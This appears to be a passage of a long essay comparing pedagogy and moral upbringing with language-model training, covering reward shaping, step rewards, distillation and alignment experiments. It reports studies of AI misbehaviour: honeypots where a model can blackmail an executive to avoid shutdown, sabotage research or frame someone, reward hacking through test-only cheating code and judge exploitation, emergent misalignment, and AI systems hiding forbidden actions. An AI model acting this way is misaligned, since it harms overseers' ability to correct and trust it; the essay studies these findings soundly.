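Designers of reinforcement learning systems face a similar choice. If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, an agent may almost never earn it. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. The name comes from behavioural psychology, where a trainer teaches a pigeon to peck a disc by rewarding it first for turning towards the disc, then only for approaching it, and finally only for pecking it.

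Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, drew on this work to train an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting a reward whenever it headed towards the goal. This reward never changed, whereas an animal trainer would have stopped rewarding the first approximation once the animal had mastered it.

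In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) reduces the problem to four positions in a row, with the goal just beyond the fourth. Each move between positions has a reward of −1, and the move from the fourth position to the goal has a reward of 100. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move between positions towards the goal. A step forward then has a reward of 2 and a step back still has a reward of −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and it can repeat this forever.

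Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids such loops. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising the state is. The bonus for moving from s to the next state s′ is

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts γᵗ times its face value. Over a whole path from s₀ to s_T, the discounted bonuses add up to

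[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second, once multiplied out, contains −γΦ(s₁). Every potential between the start and the end cancels in this way, which leaves

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the designer sets Φ to zero wherever the task ends, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. The bonus therefore changes the total reward of every policy (a rule for choosing actions) by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from simple rescaling of the rewards, any other kind of bonus can make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

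Klassen's example uses γ = 1, in which case any fixed potential at the goal will do. The four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9. A step forward still gains 3, but a step back now loses 3. For an agent that starts in the second position, the total rewards are:

| Route | No bonus | 3 for each step forward | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step forward and one back | −2 | +1 | −2 |
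| Straight to the goal | 98 | 104 | 104 |
| One loop, then to the goal | 96 | 105 | 102 |

With the simple bonus, the detour scores higher than the direct route, and each further loop adds another point. With the potential-based bonus, both routes gain exactly 6, the difference in potential between the goal and the starting position, so the direct route still scores 2 more than the detour.

The theorem guarantees that the bonus does no lasting harm, but not that it speeds up learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common algorithms, the bonus has the same effect as adding Φ to the agent's initial estimates of how much reward to expect. The bonus therefore amounts to prior knowledge given at the start, even though it looks like encouragement along the way. The ideal potential would be the true value of every state,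 as Klassen notes, but a designer who knew those values would already have solved the task.

According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has used simpler bonuses that lack the guarantee. Researchers took the idea of rewarding progress from behavioural psychology, but they needed algebra to explain when it goes wrong.

### Marking steps and marking answers

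When a language model solves a mathematics problem, outcome supervision rewards only the final answer, while process supervision rewards each step. If the solution is right, both methods indicate that every step was right, so process supervision adds information only when the solution is wrong. A marker who stops at the first mistake then adds only its location, which for a ten-step solution is at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

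Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the methods on GSM8K using a model with 70 billion weights. Several of their methods use a reward model, a second network trained to score solutions. They trained one reward model on whether final answers were right and another on people's labels for individual steps. The table shows how often the final answer was wrong and, among solutions with right answers, how often at least one step was wrong.

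| Training | Wrong final answers (%) | Right answers with a wrong step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement on final answers | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Reinforcement from the outcome-trained judge | 13.8 | 5.5 |
| Human solutions, then the outcome-trained judge | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Human solutions, then the process-trained judge | 12.9 | 3.8 |

In every row a judge also helped to choose the final answer from 96 attempts.

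When a model was rewarded only for its final answers, many of its solutions reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. A model first trained to imitate human solutions made far fewer of these mistakes, and the choice of labels used to train the judge then made little difference. The error rates of 3.4% and 3.8% differed by much less than the uncertainty in either figure.

The outcome-trained judge's assessments also matched people's labels for the steps more closely than the right-or-wrong labels it had learned from. Perhaps checking the steps was the easiest way to predict whether an answer was right. Uesato and colleagues caution that this result may be specific to their dataset, but it shows that the feedback a model receives can differ in type from the labels used to train its judge.

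*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) moved to competition problems and used far more labels, covering about 800,000 steps from 75,000 solutions. A judge based on GPT-4 was trained on these labels, and from many attempts at each test problem it picked the one it rated highest. Its picks were right for 78.2% of 500 problems, a higher share than for an outcome-trained judge or a majority vote.

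The two large judges had trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer comparison with smaller judges. These all trained on the same solutions, labelled by one of the large judges instead of by people. Process labels gave better results at every dataset size.

But the researchers deliberately did not train the model that wrote the solutions on any of this feedback, so their result is about training a model to mark solutions, while VanLehn's is about pupils who receive feedback. A better marker may well help a model to learn, but testing that would take a separate experiment.

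### Step rewards after DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a language model that learned to reason mainly through checks on its final answers. Its developers also tried rewarding individual steps but gave up for three reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. And a model in training learns to exploit the judge that scores its steps, so developers have to keep retraining the judge, which takes extra resources. The paper still reports that such judges are good at ranking finished answers, which is the use Lightman and colleagues had tested, and notes that the failure does not prove the approach unworkable.

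The first two reasons match the limits of tutoring software. Step-based tutors succeed in subjects where experts can list the steps beforehand, and there is often no such list for a language model's reasoning.

The third reason is that, as in the bicycle example, the model can increase its reward without improving its solution. Suppose a judge estimates the probability q that each step is correct, and the reward for the step is q. Ten steps at q = 0.9 earn 9 and twenty earn 18, so the model gains by padding its solution. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a version in which the reward is log q. Ten steps then lose 1.05 and twenty lose 2.11, which removes the reward for padding but encourages the model to skip steps.

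A potential-based bonus would avoid both problems. It would reward each change in the judge's estimate of how likely the whole attempt is to succeed, with the estimate reset to zero at the end. Padding would earn nothing because it would leave the estimate unchanged, and any bonus for a false step that raised the estimate would be cancelled by a later fall. The bonuses would add up to the same total for every attempt at a problem, so they could help only if the algorithm used them to assign credit to individual steps.

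*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) notes that feedback on steps can make training unstable and reasoning needlessly long. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds that a model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

By 2026 much of the research had moved on from asking whether step rewards are useful. *VeriGate* (2026) treats answer checks as reliable but sparse and step scores as dense but open to exploitation, and examines how to combine them while keeping the checks' reliability.

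Other researchers try to get step scores without using step labels. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a judge model reasons about a solution, marks each step, and then predicts whether the final answer is right. Only the final prediction earns a reward. If checking the steps carefully leads to better predictions, training should strengthen the checking too. After training on only 3,200 solutions without step labels, a judge with 4 billion weights did well on a test of finding mistakes in reasoning.

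This approach has its own difficulty because a wrong answer does not reveal which step caused it. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) addresses this by treating a solution as only as good as its worst step, so that a judge learns to attribute a wrong answer to the step that looks weakest.

### Written critiques

Von Hippel notes that pupils learn more from corrections that address processes and concepts than from hearing only whether an answer is right or wrong. A correction in a prompt does not change a language model's weights, but developers can use a written critique to train the model in at least two ways.

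The more direct way is to use it to produce a better example.

1. The model attempts a problem.
2. A person or another model writes a critique of the attempt.
3. The model revises its solution with the critique in view.
4. If the revision passes a check, the program removes the critique and trains the model to give the revised solution to the original problem.

The last step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The critique improves the training data, but the model learns from the explanation itself only if the explanation is part of the text it is trained to write.

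The other way is to use the text to score the tokens that the model has already written. *CORD* (2026), a method for training agents, scores each attempt twice with the same model, once with the normal prompt and once with additional written advice about the task. The score for a token is

log p(token, with the advice) − log p(token, without it)

Suppose the advice lowers the probability of a token from 0.6 to 0.1. The score is log(0.1/0.6), or −1.79, and training makes the token less likely even without the advice. If the advice doesn't change a token's probability, the score is zero. CORD uses general advice, but a critique of the particular attempt could replace it.

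Both methods work only to the extent that the model can already act on a critique. If it cannot, its revision will be no better and its token probabilities will not shift in a useful direction. A pupil may also fail to understand a correction, but a tutor who notices can try another explanation.

### A teacher that scores the student's own attempts

*Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on post-training software, points out that in ordinary distillation the student model imitates teacher text that it would rarely produce on its own. Once the student makes a mistake the teacher would not have made, it is in a situation its training never covered. On-policy distillation addresses this by training the student on text it writes itself.

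1. The student attempts a problem.
2. The teacher reads the attempt and computes, at every position, the probability that it would have chosen the same token.
3. The program scores each token by comparing the two models' probabilities.
4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

The score, as *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) defines it, is

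log p(token, teacher) − log p(token, student)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the score is log(0.1), or −2.30. If the student gave it 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the score is log(4), or 1.39. If both models give the token the same probability, the score is zero.

*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) treats the method as reinforcement learning with the teacher as the source of reward. The student's attempts determine which tokens get feedback, and the teacher supplies the target for each one. An attempt of 2,000 tokens therefore gets 2,000 scores, where an answer check would give it one. These scores are noisy because the most common version of the method scores only the token the student happened to choose at each position. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version that compares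 several likely tokens at each position, which gives a denser signal but takes more memory.

On average, the scores push the student to reduce the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. As *Muted Distillation* (2026) explains, this divergence penalises the student for writing what the teacher would not. The penalty for dropping some of what the teacher would write is small. Suppose the teacher uses algebra for half of its solutions and a graph for the other half. A student that always uses algebra has a divergence of log 2, or 0.69, at that choice. Suppose instead that the teacher uses algebra 99.9% of the time and guesses 0.1% of the time. A student that guesses half the time has a divergence of 2.76. The student may therefore end up with a narrower range of methods than its teacher.

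The scores also measure agreement with the teacher rather than correctness. A valid step that the teacher would be unlikely to produce gets a low score, and the student may pick up unintended traits from the teacher. Miles can combine the scores with a reward for solving the task, so that correctness also counts.

### Denser signal, better data or tutoring

DeepSeek's developers compared ordinary distillation with reinforcement learning on Qwen models with 32 billion weights. They trained one model with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps and trained the other to imitate about 800,000 examples they had prepared with the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved.

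| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

These differences are large, but the comparison did not hold computation equal, and it left out the computation needed to train the teacher. Distillation probably takes less computation if a strong teacher already exists, but it may take far more if a developer has to train one first. As in Anania's and Burke's experiments, the more successful learner received several advantages at once.

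One possible explanation is a denser signal, with a target for every token. Another is better data. For the reasoning problems, the developers kept only correct solutions, generated by a model that could solve problems the student could not. They also report that models trained on a strong teacher's output consistently did better than models trained directly on human-written data. Both kinds of text supply a target for every token, so density cannot explain that difference.

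The method has very little in common with tutoring, and its closest equivalent in school is a large book of worked solutions. The developers used the same 800,000 examples for student models ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights, and did not adapt the examples to any particular model's mistakes.

On-policy distillation does respond to the student's own work. To find out how much this contributes, a researcher could train four copies of one student with the same total computation, counting the teacher's share:

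- Copy A imitates the teacher's solutions.
- Copy B gets the teacher's score for every token of its own attempts.
- Copy C gets the same scores averaged into a single mark for each attempt.
- Copy D gets a pass or a fail from an answer checker.

If B did better than C, the denser signal would explain the gain. If C did better than D, the gain would come from information the teacher provides beyond the right answer. If B did better than A, that would suggest that feedback on the student's own work is valuable, which is the result closest to tutoring. A simpler explanation, though, is that only B trains the student on text it has written itself, which is what it has to continue at the test.

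Lightman and colleagues held the training solutions fixed and found that labels on each step worked better than labels on only the final answer, but they were training models to judge solutions rather than produce them. DeepSeek's comparison shows that a strong teacher's solutions can be extremely useful, but not which advantage of those solutions matters most.

### Misconceptions and gradients

Suppose a pupil writes 52 − 38 = 26 and 71 − 45 = 34. Both answers follow from the same mistaken rule of taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column. A good tutor could infer the rule and then choose a task that exposes it, such as checking the first answer by adding 26 and 38.

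On-policy distillation would lower the probability of writing "2" after "52 − 38 =" and of writing "3" after "71 − 45 =", but it would not identify the rule behind the two errors. Many such corrections might remove the rule, or they might fix only problems that look similar. Once the student has written "2", no second digit can make the answer right, yet the teacher still has to score the "6" that follows. *Gains and Collapse* stresses that researchers need to check how reliable a teacher's scores are on student-written text like this.

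But real tutors rarely do what the good tutor in this example does. VanLehn's *What Do Human Tutors Do?* reviews studies of adults tutoring one pupil at a time. Tutors usually know which correct ideas a pupil has not yet mastered, but they seldom know the pupil's misconceptions or ask questions that would reveal them. Giving tutors detailed diagnoses of misconceptions typically did not change their behaviour or make them more effective. Tutors tend to reteach the correct method, which is enough for most pupils.

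Gradient descent, which moves a model towards the right answer without identifying why it was wrong, is therefore closer to ordinary tutoring than the ideal of tutoring suggests. This also means that diagnosing misconceptions cannot explain most of the benefit pupils get from tutors, so its absence from gradient descent is a poor reason to expect training to fail.

Tutoring and gradient-based training differ more clearly in how they handle errors. In one study that VanLehn cites, tutors openly acknowledged only 24% of pupils' errors. Tutors often pause or ask a question instead, so that the pupil can find and repair the mistake. Novice tutors commonly prompt too much, which reduces errors but also learning. In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores every token, and the student's weights change without the student first having to find its own mistakes.

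The same difference applies to praise. A meta-analysis that VanLehn also cites covered hundreds of studies of feedback and found that praise slightly reduced people's performance, by 0.17 standard deviations. Unlike a model given a positive score in reinforcement learning, a pupil has to interpret praise, and may decide that the work is already good enough.

Developers can give a teacher model some of a tutor's freedom to choose what to say. AutoScaffold's teacher, for example, studied the student's failures before choosing its advice. But the advice changed the student's weights only through the marks on the attempts that followed.

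## Moral upbringing as a model for alignment training

Alignment training is the part of post-training that aims to give a model the values its developers intend, so that it behaves well even in situations they did not foresee. Its success is hard to judge, because a model that behaves well on a test may have learned only how to behave on tests like it. Parents have a similar difficulty, yet most children turn out decently without being prepared for every temptation, which makes upbringing an appealing guide. The comparison goes back to Turing's child machine, though Turing was more concerned with intelligence than with conduct.

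### The argument from upbringing

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Children acquire stable values from example, explanation and correction.
2. A language model gets examples and explanations from human text, and correction from feedback in post-training.
3. A learner's values depend mainly on the teaching it gets, and much less on how the learner works.
4. Similar teaching should therefore give a model values similar to those of a well-raised person.

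People who make the argument seldom state premise 3, but most of the disagreement is about it.

The computer scientist De Kai takes the comparison furthest in his book *Raising AI* (2025), arguing that AI systems learn from how people behave around them, so everyone who uses them is partly their parent. A commentary in Lawfare similarly describes Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, as "trying to build a person".

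In 2022, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner made a more careful case in *Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment*, pointing out that people are the only known general intelligences with human values and that researchers can study how those values form. Their account, *The shard theory of human values*, starts from crude inborn rewards, such as the taste of sugar. When a baby drinks juice, the reward strengthens whatever mental activity led to the drink. Over time, the child develops a preference for juice that shapes its plans even when no juice is in sight. Turner also argued that genes cannot directly specify a concern about something like death, because the concept has no fixed place in the brain until the child learns it.

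If simple rewards and ordinary learning can produce human values, training might produce good values in a machine. But this only partly supports premise 3, because Pope and Turner's account requires suitable inborn rewards as well as suitable experiences.

Critics emphasize what is inborn in children. In *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compared raising an AI kindly to unscrewing a lever from a machine and expecting it to work elsewhere. He argued that kindness makes a child kinder because evolution built the machinery that responds to it. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, has argued since 2022 that human morality relies on innate social drives, such as compassion and the wish for approval, and that an AI without them would not become kind by growing up in a loving family.

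Premise 1 also has a weakness. Studies of twins and adopted children find that growing up in the same home makes people only slightly more alike in adult personality. But these studies compare ordinary homes, so they do not show that children would develop good values with no upbringing at all.

Children and models also learn from feedback differently. A child can ask why a parent objected, or decide that the parent was wrong. A gradient step makes rewarded text more probable regardless of why it was rewarded, so a model learns to flatter if raters prefer flattery.

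Language models complicate the critics' case because pretraining teaches them to imitate people, who do have social drives. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* argues that human-like behaviour appears to be the default in such models, so developers need not instil it. On this view, pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and post-training mostly selects and refines one of them. This competes with the upbringing account, in which teaching builds the character.

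Neither account guarantees that the values are real. *Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?*, an essay accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that a model's apparent preferences may belong to a character it is playing. Its guess in 2025 was that a tangle of mechanisms drove models at the time, with different ones active in different contexts.

### Reasoned discipline

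The parenting advice to give reasons as well as rules is specific enough to test on models. The psychologist Martin Hoffman distinguished three kinds of discipline. Power assertion means using force, threats or the removal of privileges. Love withdrawal means showing the child coldness or disappointment. Induction means explaining how the child's action affected someone else, as in "you made him cry when you took his toy".

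In 1967 Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein compared how parents disciplined children of about twelve with measures of the children's moral development, such as guilt after wrongdoing. In middle-class families, children whose mothers relied on induction tended to score well, and those whose mothers relied on power assertion tended to score poorly. The pattern was much weaker in working-class families. The study was correlational, so some of the effect may run the other way, since a considerate child is easier to reason with.

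Experiments give some support. In 1969 Ross Parke punished young boys with a loud buzzer when they reached for attractive toys, then left them alone with the toys. Boys who had also been given a reason not to touch the toys, such as that they might break, touched them less. This shows that giving a reason can improve obedience for a few minutes, but not that it instills lasting values.

Hoffman explains the benefit in terms of empathy. Induction draws the child's attention to the victim's distress. The child feels some of that distress, and knowing that they caused it turns the feeling into guilt. Later, the child remembers the message better than who delivered it, and experiences the message as their own.

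Anthropic has moved towards giving reasons as well. Claude's earlier constitution, the document that describes how the model should behave, focused on explicit principles and guardrails, according to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). Its replacement, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues' *Claude's Constitution* (2026), explains the reasoning behind its guidance. It also predicts that a model taught a rule such as recommending professional help, even when this does not serve the person, might generalise to being the kind of entity that puts covering itself first.

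### Training on actions and training on reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports experiments that come close to testing Hoffman's finding on a model. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three honeypots, which are fictional situations that give a model an opportunity to misbehave. In one, a model working through a company's emails learns that the executive about to shut it down is having an affair, and it can blackmail him. In the other two, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

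| Further training | Size (tokens) | Average misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusing to misbehave in similar situations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users on their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Every example in the second row showed an assistant resisting a temptation much like those in the test, yet misconduct fell by only a third. For the third row, the researchers added instructions while generating the responses, telling the assistant, for example, to be open about uncertainty and opposed to deception, and removed them before training. In these responses the assistant still refused, but it usually discussed its ethical obligations first.

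In the advice examples, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one, the security architect of a power grid asks how far to let automated defences act without human approval. Training on these examples worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations like the test. It also gave the best result on a broader automated audit, whereas training on situations like the test did not improve results on held-out audits.

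The comparison favours giving reasons, but the instructions also changed things other than the amount of reasoning. In one training response, the writer describes itself as "explicitly opposed to deception", which almost repeats the deleted instruction. The model may therefore have learned to act as if that instruction were always present.

A second result suggests that reasons alone are not enough. In the last step of making the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. Without that step, misconduct was 19%, barely below the 22% for the untrained model. The unrevised answers also gave advice on ethical dilemmas, presumably with reasons, so the content of the reasons seems to matter a great deal. The advice data was also not wholly independent of the test, because the process that generated it began with a summary of the behaviour that worried the researchers.

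Before the usual fine-tuning, Kutasov and colleagues also trained a base model on text that contains no conversation with a user: invented blog posts, papers and podcast transcripts about the constitution, and fictional stories about AIs behaving well. Training on a large, carefully built set of these texts lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. The model learned the constitution less well when the same material was turned into questions and answers.

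Few parents would teach a child honesty through thousands of invented articles about how honest the child is, and the researchers do not use child-rearing to justify training a model this way. They suggest that when alignment training leaves a gap, the model falls back on expectations about AI that it learned from pretraining data, which includes a lot of science fiction about AIs that behave badly. Training on the invented documents and stories, they argue, changes those expectations. In support, they report that Claude misbehaved more often in a sabotage test when the scenario gave the AI a different name.

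Many of the stories show an AI setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation, because the researchers hoped that a psychologically healthy character would generalise as a healthy person does. They are unsure whether this content mattered, since any stories about kind AIs might have worked.

Behaviour in the honeypots also improved faster when the researchers added descriptions of software tools and more varied instructions to existing safety exercises. These additions had no moral content, and the tools were of no use in the exercises. The likelier explanation is that the training covered a wider range of the situations in which a model works, which is also the remedy that *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes. The essay expresses the hope that AI can generalise ethical judgements as well as some people do.

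### How far the lessons spread

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey, who leads the Anthropic team that studies models' internal workings, reports that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By the time he wrote the update, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

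The two reports are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that a few kinds of training carried over to a few tests, mostly on older models, and that the most obvious kind did not carry over well. They also found that a model answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, so the training had not fully led the model to describe the constitution's values as its own. Lindsey's assessment covers much more behaviour, but it is a summary judgement rather than an experiment, so it cannot show which methods failed.

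Results from outside Anthropic are also mixed. OpenAI researchers reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios, with rewards for traits such as truthfulness, improved a model's behaviour quite broadly. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main findings on one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but got much weaker results on others. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

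What a model learns from an example also depends on its earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification of their values, then gave them identical alignment fine-tuning. Models trained on different specifications ended up with different values. Similarly, two children can draw different lessons from the same example if they have heard different explanations for it.

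### Narrow lessons with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The trained model then gave misaligned answers, such as that AIs should enslave humans, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The original model gave none. Training on the same code did not have this effect on those questions when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

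The analogy with upbringing fits these results easily. A child whose parents reward cheating may become dishonest in general, whereas one who learns about locks in a locksmith's class does not become a burglar. But the analogy would have fitted just as well if the misbehavior had been limited to code, because children also learn that different rules apply in different places. Researchers Betley's group surveyed before publication did not expect the result.

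Later experiments are harder to fit to the analogy with moral upbringing. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. This made the model more misaligned in general, while training on popular tastes did not. A parent would hardly expect a child's odd taste in music to lead to hostility towards humanity. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model associates the examples with malign intent and shifts away from its usual helpful character. That fits the persona selection account, in which unusual tastes are evidence about which character is speaking.

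Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning in 2025. They told a model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then filtered out everything except the numbers and trained a second model on the lists. The second model named the owl about 60% of the time when asked for its favourite animal, up from 12%. Lists written by a misaligned model passed on misalignment in the same way.

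The trait passed between models only if they started from the same, or closely matched, weights. The reason is mathematical. Suppose both models start from weights θ, and the teacher's training moves it to θ + εd, where d is a direction and ε is small. For any input, let J be the matrix of slopes that gives the effect of each weight on the output. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by roughly εJd. If the student takes a gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

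ηεJᵀJd

where η is the learning rate. The overlap of this step with the teacher's direction d is

ηε‖Jd‖²

which is never negative. So even if the input is a list of numbers, a small step towards the teacher's output cannot take the student further from the teacher along d, and usually brings it closer. If the student starts from different weights, its slopes are different and the guarantee disappears.

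Children pick up attitudes that their parents never put into words, but they do so through tone, habits and other things that any child could notice. Subliminal learning violates premise 3 more directly, because the same training data affects two models differently depending on their starting weights, and the content of the data doesn't show what a model will learn from it.

### Inoculation prompting

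Developers often have training examples that teach something useful along with something they don't want. In October 2025 two groups published the same remedy, which they called inoculation prompting. Developers add an instruction to the training examples telling the model to produce the unwanted behaviour, then remove that instruction when using the model.

Tan and colleagues trained a model on mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. After ordinary training, the model had learned both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model afterwards answered in English and still often used capitals. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to training on insecure code greatly reduced general misalignment, although the model still learned to write insecure code.

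In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model entirely on cheating solutions to programming problems, which passed only the visible test. After training with two of the four instructions they tried, including one that asked for code that works only on that test, the model wrote correct programs more often than before. Unrelated instructions, such as one to avoid the programming language C#, worked much less well, so changing the prompt was not enough by itself.

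In 1975, Richard Miller, Philip Brickman and Diana Bolen found that telling schoolchildren they were tidy made them tidier than telling them they ought to be. Under the upbringing model, this suggests that telling a learner it is evil while rewarding bad conduct would be about the worst thing a teacher could do.

Defenders of the method have looked for better comparisons. Anthropic has likened it to the party game Werewolf, in which nobody thinks a player dishonest for lying, and to a child who plays a bully in a school play. In both comparisons, the learner knows that the conduct is permitted because the situation is special. The method's name suggests a vaccine. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) makes the same comparison for a related method, which pushes a model's internal activity towards a bad trait during training.

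The mechanistic explanation is that a model has little to learn from behaviour that it already expects. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) puts this in a formula. Let π₀ be the model before training, x the request, y the response, C₀ the normal prompt and C_s the prompt with the added instruction. The instruction makes the response more likely by

A = log π₀(y | x, C_s) − log π₀(y | x, C₀)

If the training examples imply a reward r for the response under the normal prompt, the reward that remains under the instruction is r − βA, where β sets the scale.

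For example, take β = 1 and treat the two habits separately. Suppose the model answers in Spanish with probability 0.001 under the normal prompt and 0.95 under the instruction, and uses capitals with probability 0.001 under both.

| Habit | r, normal prompt | A | Reward that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 6.91 | 6.86 | 0.05 |
| Capitals | 6.91 | 0 | 6.91 |

Almost all the pressure to learn Spanish has gone, while the pressure to learn capitals is unchanged.

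### Permission or probability

The permission explanation predicts that a prompt will work when it makes the conduct acceptable, while the probability explanation predicts that a prompt will work when it makes the conduct likely, whether or not it permits it.

Tan and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the permission account from the probability account. They first taught a model to answer in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". Inoculation prompts that depended on such an association worked after this training but not before it. Telling a model its name doesn't permit it to do anything, so this result is good evidence for the probability account.

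Wichers and colleagues found a looser version of the same relationship. In four of five settings, prompts that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training tended to inoculate better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, no prompt drew out any cheating beforehand, yet several still worked, which the formula does not explain. Small changes in wording could also matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made a model much less likely to agree with users' mistakes, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" removed much of the benefit.

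*Teaching Claude Why* tests the reverse. Kutasov and colleagues placed an instruction to be ruthless, which makes misconduct more likely, before well-behaved responses. They report that training on these responses reduced misconduct more than training on them without the instruction. In the formula, A is negative for good conduct under such a prompt, so the model has more to learn from it. A teacher who told a class to be ruthless and then showed them examples of kindness would probably just confuse them.

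Inoculation can also tie bad behaviour to a kind of context without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes eight copies of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. They did well on standard tests but still gave misaligned answers under various other instructions. Those instructions did not have this effect on the original model or on models trained on secure code.

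Similarity of meaning only partly defines that context. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a variant that marks the bad examples with an invented word. The misalignment score on familiar kinds of question was 0.21 with an ordinary prompt, 0.38 when the prompt mentioned a sandbox and 0.51 when it mentioned quarantine. Negating the instruction often still brought out the bad behaviour. This counts against reading the instruction as permission, because a child who has played a bully on stage can tell "this is a play" from "this is not a play". The strength of the effect varied widely between training runs.

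*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that a model's internal state is a better predictor than a prompt's wording of how strongly a suppressed behaviour returns. The behaviour came back more strongly when a prompt put the model into a state close to the one it had during training. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in one family of models, but researchers can use the measure before seeing how the model behaves.

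If the vaccine comparison holds, an inoculated model should resist later training on bad examples even without the protective prompt. The formula gives no reason to expect this, because the model learned little about the trait in the first round of training.

### Predictions and retellings

The advice to give reasons is the most useful part of the upbringing model, because researchers can use it to predict which of two training sets should generalise better. To test it more strictly, they could hold the assistant's decisions and the length of the text constant and vary only the explanation. One copy of the model would train on reasons that fit each dilemma, another on reasons taken from other dilemmas, and a third on neutral text. If mismatched reasons worked as well as fitting ones, the benefit would come from frequent ethical language and not from understanding why an action is right.

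Even a clear success for fitting reasons would not test Hoffman's explanation. A decision to refuse blackmail applies to few situations, but sentences about honesty or oversight use words and ideas that recur in many, so learning to predict them could affect behaviour widely without anything like empathy or guilt. If Hoffman's account holds for models, explanations about harm to a victim should work better than equally detailed explanations about rules or consequences for the model. Developers could test this with the same honeypots.

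The general claim that good teaching produces good values is harder to test, because supporters can judge a model's upbringing by how the model turns out, and then any result fits. The claim becomes a prediction only when they say beforehand what counts as good teaching and which situations outside training it should carry over to. Betley's experiment with insecure code and Tan's with recorder solos would have been fair tests, but the upbringing explanations for them came after the results.

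## How to test whether a learning theory transfers

A transfer claim is an argument by analogy. A teaching method works on pupils, networks resemble pupils in some respect, so the method should work on networks. Philosophers have studied what makes such arguments strong or weak, and their criteria help researchers decide what an experiment should measure.

### What makes an analogy strong

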